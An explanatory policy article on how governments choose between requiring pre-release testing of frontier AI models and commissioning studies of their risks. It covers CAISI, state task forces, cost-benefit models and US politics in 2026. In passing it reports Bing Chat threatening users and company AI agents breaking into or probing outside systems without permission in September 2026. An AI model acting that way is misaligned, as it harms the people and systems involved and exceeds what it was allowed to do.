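# Requiring tests of AI systems before release, or commissioning studies of their risks: how governments choose and what follows

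## The two tools and what each is for

Testing requirements and commissioned studies are two of the main tools governments use to address the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A testing requirement obliges a developer to test an AI system, or let someone else test it, before the public can use it. In a commissioned study, a legislature, a governor, a president or a group of countries appoints people to investigate a risk and report on it, usually with advice on what the law should be. The study places no duty on developers. Governments have turned to both tools since 2023. Many of the examples come from the United States, because its states legislate separately and many leading developers are based there.

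### Frontier models

Most of the testing rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are expensive to train and can write code, answer questions and operate software. Because the most capable models keep changing, a law needs a criterion that companies can check for themselves. The Washington think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that American bills often set the threshold by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), along with the cost of that compute or the developer's revenue. The European Union sets a lower compute threshold and lets its authorities designate smaller models directly.

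Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, uses tested capability instead. Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Compute is easy to count, and a developer can know the figure before training ends, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Capability is much closer to what worries people, but someone has to test the model to learn whether the testing rules apply to it.

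### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A tester might measure whether a model can find an exploitable flaw in an operating system, whether it misreports its own work unprompted, or whether a determined user can talk it into helping with a weapon. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before people outside the company can use the model. The company's own staff may already be using it, which is called internal deployment.

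The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, outlines how CAISI tests models. The developer hands over the model, often with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses, the tester learns little about whether it could have done the task. Specialists from other agencies may join the evaluation, and they give regular feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had not yet seen.

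CAISI concentrates on risks it can demonstrate, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI is the centre's new name, though many people still write CAISI. The name changed to match an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The state bills that CSIS compared cover a wider set of dangers. All of them include serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also include a complete loss of control over AI.

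An evaluation produces a set of measurements of one version of one model. The developer can use them to fix faults, and officials can use them to track what the technology can do, but they may not be made public. NIST's page lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, the centre had stopped publishing its research by November. Congress had been asking why since August.

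### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models in any case. They have full access, know how they trained the model, and can fix a fault as soon as they find it. CSIS found a duty or pledge to assess risk in every framework it compared, including the voluntary ones. The weakness of self-testing is that the company judging the results also profits from the release.

A third-party assessor is an organisation independent of the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices. The degree of independence varies, since the developer may choose and pay the assessor. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 and have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors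 have no deadline for finishing their work. Legislators have not settled whether to require outside testers. According to CSIS, New York and California each included this requirement in a version of their frontier AI bills but dropped it from the final text, while Illinois kept it.

Government testers have no stake in selling the models they test. They can compare models from rival companies, and they may hold secret information about weapons or foreign hackers that a company's staff cannot see. Money and politics limit what they can do. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration now wants the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the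 centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

### What a study body is

A study body is a task force, commission, working group or agency ordered to investigate and report, with no power to make or enforce rules. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2592* (2026) would have created a task force with a typical charge, to "study and evaluate the impacts, risks, workforce implications and regulatory needs" of AI. The bill never got out of committee.

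Rowell (2026), in *Legislative Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Advisory Bodies*, examined 16 bills and resolutions of this kind from the 2025 sessions of 13 states and territories. The texts usually specify the membership, which mixes lawmakers, agency officials and outside experts. Nearly all give a single group a broad subject that covers jobs, public services, the government's own use of AI, and regulation. Most of the bodies would last 12 to 24 months, and the longest would last four years. Nearly all would submit a written report of findings and recommendations, either once or every year. Rowell found none with rulemaking or enforcement power. The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Legislative Advisory Body Evidence Table* (2026) lists who convenes each body, who sits on it, what it must study, when it reports and what it may not do, so it can also serve as a checklist for drafting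 such a bill.

Illinois's task force on generative AI had to hold at least five public meetings and report by the end of the year, according to Government Technology's *States Weigh Legislation to Establish, Preserve AI Oversight*. Its duties included recommending laws to protect consumers' information and model policies for students' use of AI in school. A study can also fail to start. The version of Alaska's resolution that Government Technology described called for seven members to report by 31 January 2026 and disband two days later, but the Kansas Health Institute still listed the resolution as pending on 13 February.

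Governors and presidents commission studies as well. Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered one when he vetoed S.B. 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, in 2024, and President Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks. Countries can also commission studies jointly, as the governments at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, did when they mandated the series that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to that report. They kept full discretion over its content, although 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The report presents evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), whereas a state task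 force usually has to recommend something.

The label "task force" doesn't reliably show what a group does, and none of the following three is a study body in the sense used here. The TRAINS Taskforce gives feedback on tests. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which news reports also call a task force, negotiated the auditing deadlines with the six companies. Trump created the third group by executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

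### What each tool can settle

A test yields a finding about one model at one time. If testers find that a new model, with its safeguards off, cannot plan a working attack on a water system, that helps someone decide whether to release this model this month. The finding is weak evidence about the next version, or about the same model once a customer connects it to new software, and it has no bearing on whether developers should pay for the harm their products cause. Testing before release also misses some faults because they may appear only in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, relying on outdated information.

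A study produces findings about a class of risks, and usually recommendations for law. The people conducting it can draw on evidence from many models, and from hospitals, schools or police forces that have never trained one. They can ask whether existing law already covers a harm and whether a new rule would be worth its cost. They cannot tell a minister whether a particular model about to be released is safe. A task force that takes 18 months may also describe models that their developers have already replaced.

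Car safety shows how the two kinds of knowledge can fit together. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. A crash test matters partly because there is a standard the car can fail. CAISI's evaluations have no such binding standard, so a model can do badly in one without its developer breaking any rule. Someone still has to decide what counts as failing, which a measurement alone won't settle.

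### From voluntary testing to a release gate

Several arrangements fall between a study alone and a rule that can stop a release. The table ranks them by how much they compel the developer.

| Form | What the developer must do | Who decides on release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study alone | Nothing | Developer | Kansas's proposed task force |
| Voluntary testing agreement | Only what it has agreed to | Developer | CAISI's agreements with AI companies |
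| Disclosure duty | Publish its safety plans | Developer | California's S.B. 53 |
| Testing mandate | Test the model, or give a tester access, before deployment | Developer, once the test is done | Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (a federal bill) |
| Release gate | Wait for a passed test or official consent | Government | MONITOR Act (a federal bill) |

CAISI's agreements are the main American example of voluntary testing. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Executive Order 14409 adds an access period, a set number of days in which a tester has the model before release. The government gets up to 30 days with the model before other trusted partners do, but it has no power to stop the release. The Congressional Research Service says this could leave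 gaps because major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find problems.

A disclosure duty binds everyone it covers, but it requires only documents. Under S.B. 53, a developer must publish its safety framework and disclose whether it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. The government therefore doesn't necessarily learn more from a more compulsory tool. A voluntary agreement can let a government tester examine the model itself, while a disclosure law may produce only a redacted document.

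A testing mandate makes the test a legal duty. A release gate also makes release depend on the result or on an authority's consent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Of these, only the MONITOR Act sets up full licensing, which requires approval before any covered release. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were also working on a blocking power. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell then released her own framework, which includes a federal testing role, as reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026).

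A developer can face more pressure than an arrangement's formal place on this scale suggests. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, although its testing scheme was voluntary. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

Standing research institutes can work at any point on the scale. When the U.S. Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it told the new centre to evaluate American and foreign systems and to develop testing methods with other agencies. CAISI also writes guidelines and helps industry draft voluntary standards, which is closer to what a study body does. The British AI Security Institute also runs tests and builds testing software. Unlike a task force, a standing institute does not dissolve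 when it delivers a report, so its staff can apply what they learn from one model to the next.

### Timeline

- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110
- November 2023: Bletchley AI Safety Summit
- May 2024: Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments
- June 2024: EU AI Act
- August 2024: US testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI
- September 2024: veto of California's S.B. 1047
- December 2024: report of the Illinois generative AI task force
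- 20 January 2025: rescission of Executive Order 14110
- June 2025: CAISI; California Report on Frontier AI Policy
- September 2025: California's S.B. 53
- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act
- February 2026: International AI Safety Report 2026
- 5 May 2026: CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409
- September 2026: White House accord with six companies
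- 7 October 2026: Cantwell framework
- By 4 December 2026: FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

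## Deciding whether the missing knowledge calls for a test or a study

Officials who worry about an AI risk usually lack a specific piece of knowledge, and what they lack should decide whether they require a test or commission a study. A short series of questions can help them choose.

### Five questions to ask in order

1. Is the unknown about this model or about the whole class? Tests suit questions about one model, and studies suit questions about a class, such as how often new models turn out to be dangerous. Test results can also add up to knowledge about a class if someone collects and compares them.

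2. Who holds the information? Before release the developer holds nearly all of it, and a typical task force has no power to demand it. Microsoft's Bing Chat, announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against letting engineers put dangers in writing, because the documents can help the other side in a lawsuit. To get at knowledge like this, a government needs a legal duty or at least a testing agreement. Where hospitals, schools or police forces hold the information, a study body can often just ask.

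3. Could a harm be undone? A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. A developer that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot call back the copies. Habits can be as hard to reverse as files: Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. If officials can reverse a release cheaply, they can allow it and study what happens. If they can't, they need the knowledge beforehand.

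4. Does an accepted test exist? A duty to test is worth little if specialists don't agree on how to measure the danger. Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked how capable a model was in general. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the study that Governor Newsom commissioned, say the field lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Where no accepted test exists, a government can pay for one, or it can require access for testers without setting a pass mark. Even an accepted test leaves open what a pass or a fail tells you about the model.

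5. Could any finding change the decision? Waiting has a value when a commitment is irreversible and its results are uncertain, but the OECD adds a third condition, an opportunity to learn more in the meantime. Before commissioning a study, a minister can write down which finding would lead to a bill and which would not. If the minister would do the same thing either way, the study only causes delay. A test has the same weakness when no developer, customer or official would hold a model back because of a bad result.

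The answers often conflict. A government may face an irreversible harm for which nobody has a good test, and then it has to weigh the drawbacks of acting on a poor test against those of waiting for a better one.

### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose releasing a dangerous model causes $50bn of harm. A test catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Testing costs $50m per release. The developer must hold back any flagged model, which costs $1bn whether or not the model is dangerous.

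If 2% of 1,000 releases are dangerous, the test catches 12 of those 20 and prevents $600bn of harm. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe models. Holding back the 61 flagged models costs $61bn, and testing all 1,000 costs $50bn. The net gain is $489bn, or $489m per release.

If only 0.1% of the 1,000 models are dangerous, the test has a 60% chance of catching the one dangerous model. The expected saving falls to $30bn, while testing and false alarms cost about as much as before, so testing now loses about $71m per release.

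With *p* as the share of models that are dangerous, the gain per release in millions of dollars is

gain = *p* × 0.6 × (50,000 − 1,000) − (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × 1,000 − 50

The first term is the harm prevented minus the cost of holding the dangerous model. The second is the cost of false alarms, and the last is the price of the test. The formula simplifies to 29,450*p* − 100, which is positive when *p* is above about 0.34%, so testing is worthwhile if more than roughly one model in 300 is dangerous.

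Suppose officials don't know whether the true share is 2% or 0.1%. They could commission an 18-month study, during which ten releases would go untested, or they could mandate testing at once and repeal the mandate if it proves wasteful. The policy after 18 months would be the same either way, so the choice affects only those ten releases. Testing them gains about $4.9bn if the true share is 2% and wastes about $0.7bn if it is 0.1%. The possible gain is seven times the possible loss, so the mandate is the better choice if the chance that the share is 2% exceeds about one in eight (12.6%). The number of releases doesn't change that threshold, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally.

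The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even share of dangerous models | Gain per release at 2% | Gain per release at 0.1% | Chance of 2% needed to mandate at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.34% | $489m | −$71m | 13% |
| Testing costs $100m | 0.51% | $439m | −$121m | 22% |
| Test catches 30% | 0.68% | $195m | −$85m | 30% |
| Test flags 20% of safe models | 0.84% | $342m | −$220m | 39% |
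| Harm is $5bn | 4.1% | −$51m | −$98m | Mandate loses either way |
| Harm is $500bn | 0.03% | $5,889m | $199m | Mandate wins either way |

The size of the harm matters most, partly because estimates of it can easily differ by a factor of ten or more. In the last two rows, learning the true share of dangerous models would not change the decision, so a study of that share would be worth nothing, but a study of how much damage a dangerous model could do might be worth a great deal. The false-alarm rate matters next most. Nearly all the models a test examines are safe, so even a small rise in that rate is expensive, though people tend to ask about how many dangerous models the test catches.

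Some assumptions don't appear in the table. One is that the 60% includes only what the official test catches and the developer's own tests would have missed. Another is that holding a model back prevents the harm, which it won't if a rival releases something equally dangerous a month later.

The example also assumes that the legislature responds promptly to the study. If it leaves a wasteful mandate in place for another thirty releases, justifying the mandate requires a 37% chance that the 2% figure is right, instead of 13%. If it repeals wasteful mandates but passes a law only half the time when a study finds real danger, and the next thirty releases otherwise go untested, the required chance drops to between 5% and 6%. Anyone using this method should therefore consider how the legislature will respond as carefully as how dangerous the models are.

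The most generous assumption is that the study can tell whether 2% or 0.1% of models are dangerous. The test flags 61 of every 1,000 models if the share is 2%, and about 51, nearly all of them safe, if it is 0.1%. Over ten releases, that means an expected 0.6 flags or 0.5. Even a government that tested every model for 18 months couldn't learn the true share by counting flags, and the share might change as models improved. The government would have to investigate each flagged model and draw on other evidence, such as near misses and experiments on how much a model helps an attacker.

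### Economic models of waiting

Economists studied the value of waiting long before the current debate over AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to develop land that nobody can restore afterwards. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out a simple version with two periods. Developing now brings a known benefit in the first period. In the second period the development turns out either well or badly, and the owner learns which before that period begins, whether or not building has started.

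An invented example shows the result. Developing now earns 1 in the first period. In the second, it earns 10 with a probability of 90% or loses 20 with a probability of 10%, so the expected total is 1 + 9 − 2 = 8. An owner who waits but expects to learn nothing has an expected total of 9 − 2 = 7, and so develops now. An owner who expects to learn the second-period outcome before deciding can develop only if it is good. This raises the expected total from waiting to 9, so waiting is better. The quasi-option value is 9 − 7 = 2, the amount that the ability to learn adds to the value of keeping the choice open.

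In this model the owner should wait whenever the expected loss (here 2) exceeds the first-period benefit (here 1). The size of the future gain doesn't matter, because an owner who waits still collects it if the news is good. For Arrow and Fisher, irreversibility counts against an action, but the decision-maker still has to weigh it against everything else.

The conclusion depends on how the information is obtained. Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when research can provide the information without any development, as when biologists look for medicines in the plants on a site. Learning is dependent when only development can provide it, as when a company drills a well to find out whether there is oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but leaves open how much is enough. For AI, a study is independent learning, while a limited release is more like drilling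 an exploratory well. A test before release falls between them because it requires the finished model but doesn't require exposing the public to it.

The argument also applies to laws. A release may be irreversible, and in practice a statute may be too. Someone who fears a dangerous release and someone who fears a bad law can both appeal to Arrow and Fisher, and they will disagree about which mistake is harder to correct.

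Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to a technology that spreads through a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, which do more damage the more capable it has become. If disaster strikes, some sectors can't switch back. Society learns about the risk only by watching whether a disaster happens. Each year without one makes a disaster seem less likely, and the number of sectors that have switched doesn't affect how fast society learns.

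Under these assumptions the best course is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large, because the potential damage grows along with the capabilities. When future gains are growing quickly, a short delay also loses little by comparison. Private companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

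In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. They warn that nobody knows the true values, and AI has already spread far faster than either path.

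The same figures suggest that people would learn little about the risk by passively waiting. After 18 months without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls only from 20% to about 19%, and after 20 years it is still about 8%. A study therefore has to produce new evidence to justify the time it takes. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn more from early use than their model allows, which would favour experiments in a few sectors.

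They also find that a regulator can improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, while letting the others choose whether to use it. The regulator then has to know which sectors are the most dangerous. A study is the natural way to find out, because the question is about a class of uses.

### Economic models of testing

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model mandatory beta testing, in which a trial with a small group of users measures harm to other people. They assume that the trial reveals this harm perfectly. The developer in their model also chooses how novel to make the system, and the harms of more novel systems are more uncertain.

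They found that requiring a test and official approval was not enough, because the regulator could block a harmful system but the developer still had a reason to design something too risky. Making the developer pay for all the harm solved the problem completely, provided the developer had the money. If its payments were capped at its revenue, liability alone was not enough either. Combining mandatory testing with this limited liability came close to the ideal, and came closer the shorter the test was relative to the system's useful life. The main drawback was testing some systems that were safe enough to release immediately.

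Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reached a different conclusion in a new version of the paper. They start with a system the developer has already designed, which removes the incentive to design something too risky. They also assume that the developer is more optimistic about the risks than the regulator, and that the regulator can't see exactly what the developer believes. In their model, the test reduces uncertainty without removing it, and a larger trial is more likely to produce useful information.

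Liability no longer works well, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax based on expected harm doesn't work either, since it would have to vary with the developer's beliefs and the developer could lie about them. Under the best policy, the regulator first decides whether to allow full release or only a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. This policy works even if the developer's liability is limited.

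The rule for the first stage shows why companies and governments disagree. Let *u* be the value of the system to one user, *h* the expected harm that each additional user causes to every other person, and *N* the number of people. Society should allow immediate release only if *u* is at least (*N* + 1)*h*, which counts the developer as one more person harmed. The developer releases if *u* is at least *h*, because it counts only the harm to itself. If *u* is at least *h* but less than (*N* + 1)*h*, the developer would release at once and society would want a trial first. This range is very wide when *N* is in the millions.

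In the two versions, testing with approval is enough if the design is fixed but not if the rules influence what companies decide to build. Real developers make new design choices every few months, which is a reason to keep some liability alongside a testing requirement.

In the 2026 model, a trial that nobody can reverse has no value, because there is no second decision for it to inform. The regulator then has to allow or forbid release on the evidence it already has. A trial on the developer's own computers can be reversed, at least for harms that stop when access stops. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos announced in April 2026, as a real example of a limited trial. Most government evaluations are different, because specialists do the testing instead of ordinary users.

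Other economists give more weight to liability. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares two competing lines of research with uncertain harms and favours tools that act after harm has occurred, especially liability. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers understand the risks better than regulators do and the two sides broadly agree about them. It works badly when the developer can't afford to pay or a court can't trace the harm to a particular model. A court may be able to trace a stolen password, but probably not the spread of false information through a whole society.

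None of these models includes a body that carries out studies. In them, the regulator already has sensible estimates of how likely and how large the harms are, and must decide what to do. In practice, somebody has to produce those estimates. Guerreiro and colleagues said in the first version of their paper that measuring the harms would take substantial expertise and computing resources.

### How much evidence should come before rules

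People who want more evidence before regulation want different things. When Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, he said AI rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand the marginal risk of AI, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting probabilities on disasters from very advanced AI, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. A 2024 essay by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took the more qualified position that a policy should meet a high standard of evidence if it commits a government heavily.

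Casper and colleagues, who collected these statements, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Researchers study what they can measure, so crude prejudice in a model's answers gets more attention than subtle prejudice. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped engineers disregard safety warnings. Many AI researchers work for, or receive money from, the companies that new rules would affect. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 2024 essay's authors had industry connections that the essay did not list. The essay later gained a general note that some authors had other affiliations.

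They also warn that calls for more research have often served to delay action, and list tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change as examples. S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco who had helped to run its campaign of denial, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". These cases show that an industry can misuse uncertainty, but they can't show how often a request for more evidence is mistaken, because the danger turned out to be real in all of them.

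Casper and colleagues distinguish between two types of rule, which helps in choosing between a test and a study. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company can sell. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, as a rule requiring nutrition labels does for food companies. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. They propose 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess risks. By their count, the United States had only one fully in place in February 2025, a government AI institute.

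A duty to test and report is therefore process regulation, while a release gate is substantive regulation. Someone who opposes a gate for lack of evidence can consistently support a testing duty. In the worked example, about half the cost of the mandate at either share comes from holding models back. A duty to test without a gate would avoid that cost, but it would prevent harm only if developers acted on the results.

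Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models practically negligible, since at worst a few companies would fill in unnecessary forms. That is fair for registration but less convincing for independent assessments, which can be expensive and slow. They answer that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. Another objection is that reporting duties could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

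By 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Everyone who wrote the 2024 essay joined a larger group that published its position in *Science*. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about that article, the group acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to block regulation. It wants governments to help create credible evidence, for instance by giving companies incentives to let outsiders test models before release. This falls short of requiring tests, so some disagreement remains. The California report, which Bommasani also helped to write, says that evidence should include predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as well as harms that have already happened. Under that standard, governments would not wait for a disaster to prove a risk.

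Even someone convinced of the danger may object to an early mandate for fear that it will write an immature test into law. The essay *Radical Optionality* describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in badly designed rules by acting too early or lose the chance to act effectively by acting too late. In a discussion published by AEI, a Washington think tank, one speaker argued that early restrictions stop good developments, and that safeguards designed around past technology may not work on later technology.

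The objection is strongest against a law that names a particular test and pass mark. Companies would then train their models to pass that test, and testers would have less reason to develop a better one. The objection is much weaker against a duty to give qualified testers access, because testers can change their methods without a new law. The California report adds that early choices tend to last, which is a reason to act carefully but also to act before companies settle into their own habits. It recommends that rules include ways to revise the thresholds that determine which models they cover.

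Governments can also introduce the duties in stages. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that companies first share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies would later run tests too, and eventually a regulator could refuse to authorise a release. When he wrote, government institutes and standards bodies were still working out what the tests should be. Under his sequence, a government can start collecting results while the methods are poor, and gets the power to block a model later, when it has better reason to trust the tests. But a dangerous model could arrive during the early stages, when the government might learn of the danger but have no power under the scheme to stop the release.

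## Why governments have chosen one or the other since 2024

Between April and December 2026, officials in Washington considered licensing AI models like medicines, a voluntary review, a Senate bill that would let the government block releases, and a promise by companies to hire their own auditors. Only the voluntary measures have taken effect. The American case helps explain why governments make such choices because many of the people involved said what they wanted and why.

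### The alarm over Mythos

When President Trump returned to office in 2025, he rescinded President Biden's order asking developers to carry out safety evaluations. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

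By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes a plan for a working group of executives and officials to design the process. Some officials wanted the government to see models first, without the power to block them. The leading companies cooperated, partly to avoid harsher measures.

Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, went much further on 6 May, saying that developers should release future models after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The FDA must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it.

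### The order Trump rejected and the one he signed

The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was far milder. Companies could choose whether to take part, and under one clause, nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing. The White House still cancelled the signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Axios doesn't report what either man said, but Fortune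 (2026) says Zuckerberg played a key role in lobbying against the order. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and one of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation".

Others close to Trump, including Bessent and his allies in the administration, reportedly wanted him to sign the order. A few days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had urged him to make testing compulsory.

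On 2 June Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found only two notable differences. The revision cut the government's access period from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who used to be Vance's counsel, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won on timing but lost the larger dispute.

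Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute liked that it was voluntary but worried about how much discretion it gave the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers. He feared that the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

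Observers soon questioned whether the scheme was truly voluntary. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed this among the open questions. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the scheme a de facto licensing system, so Sacks's worry about creeping licensing had some basis. But stopping the order would not have removed the risk. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

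### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, the Republican Senate majority leader John Thune, the Republican Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were trying to write a law. Their draft included the power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Stan reported in mid-September that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz later said he would prefer a role for "independent judges".

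Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch bill, as well as overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, took her public concerns as a sign of difficulty ahead.

Alarm about AI rose again in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and that companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems or probed them without permission. OpenAI's agents had reached government websites. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

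Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used the alarm about AI to press for a vote on their bill for a federal testing programme. They wrote in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this work informally and wanted a law to make sure it continued.

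The Republican leaders were less interested. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax". Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. When the talks stalled, Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the election.

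### 29 September

On 29 September the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Cruz objected, and one objection stops a bill under that procedure (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would have created a safety board in the Commerce Department and required developers to give the board access to new models before release.

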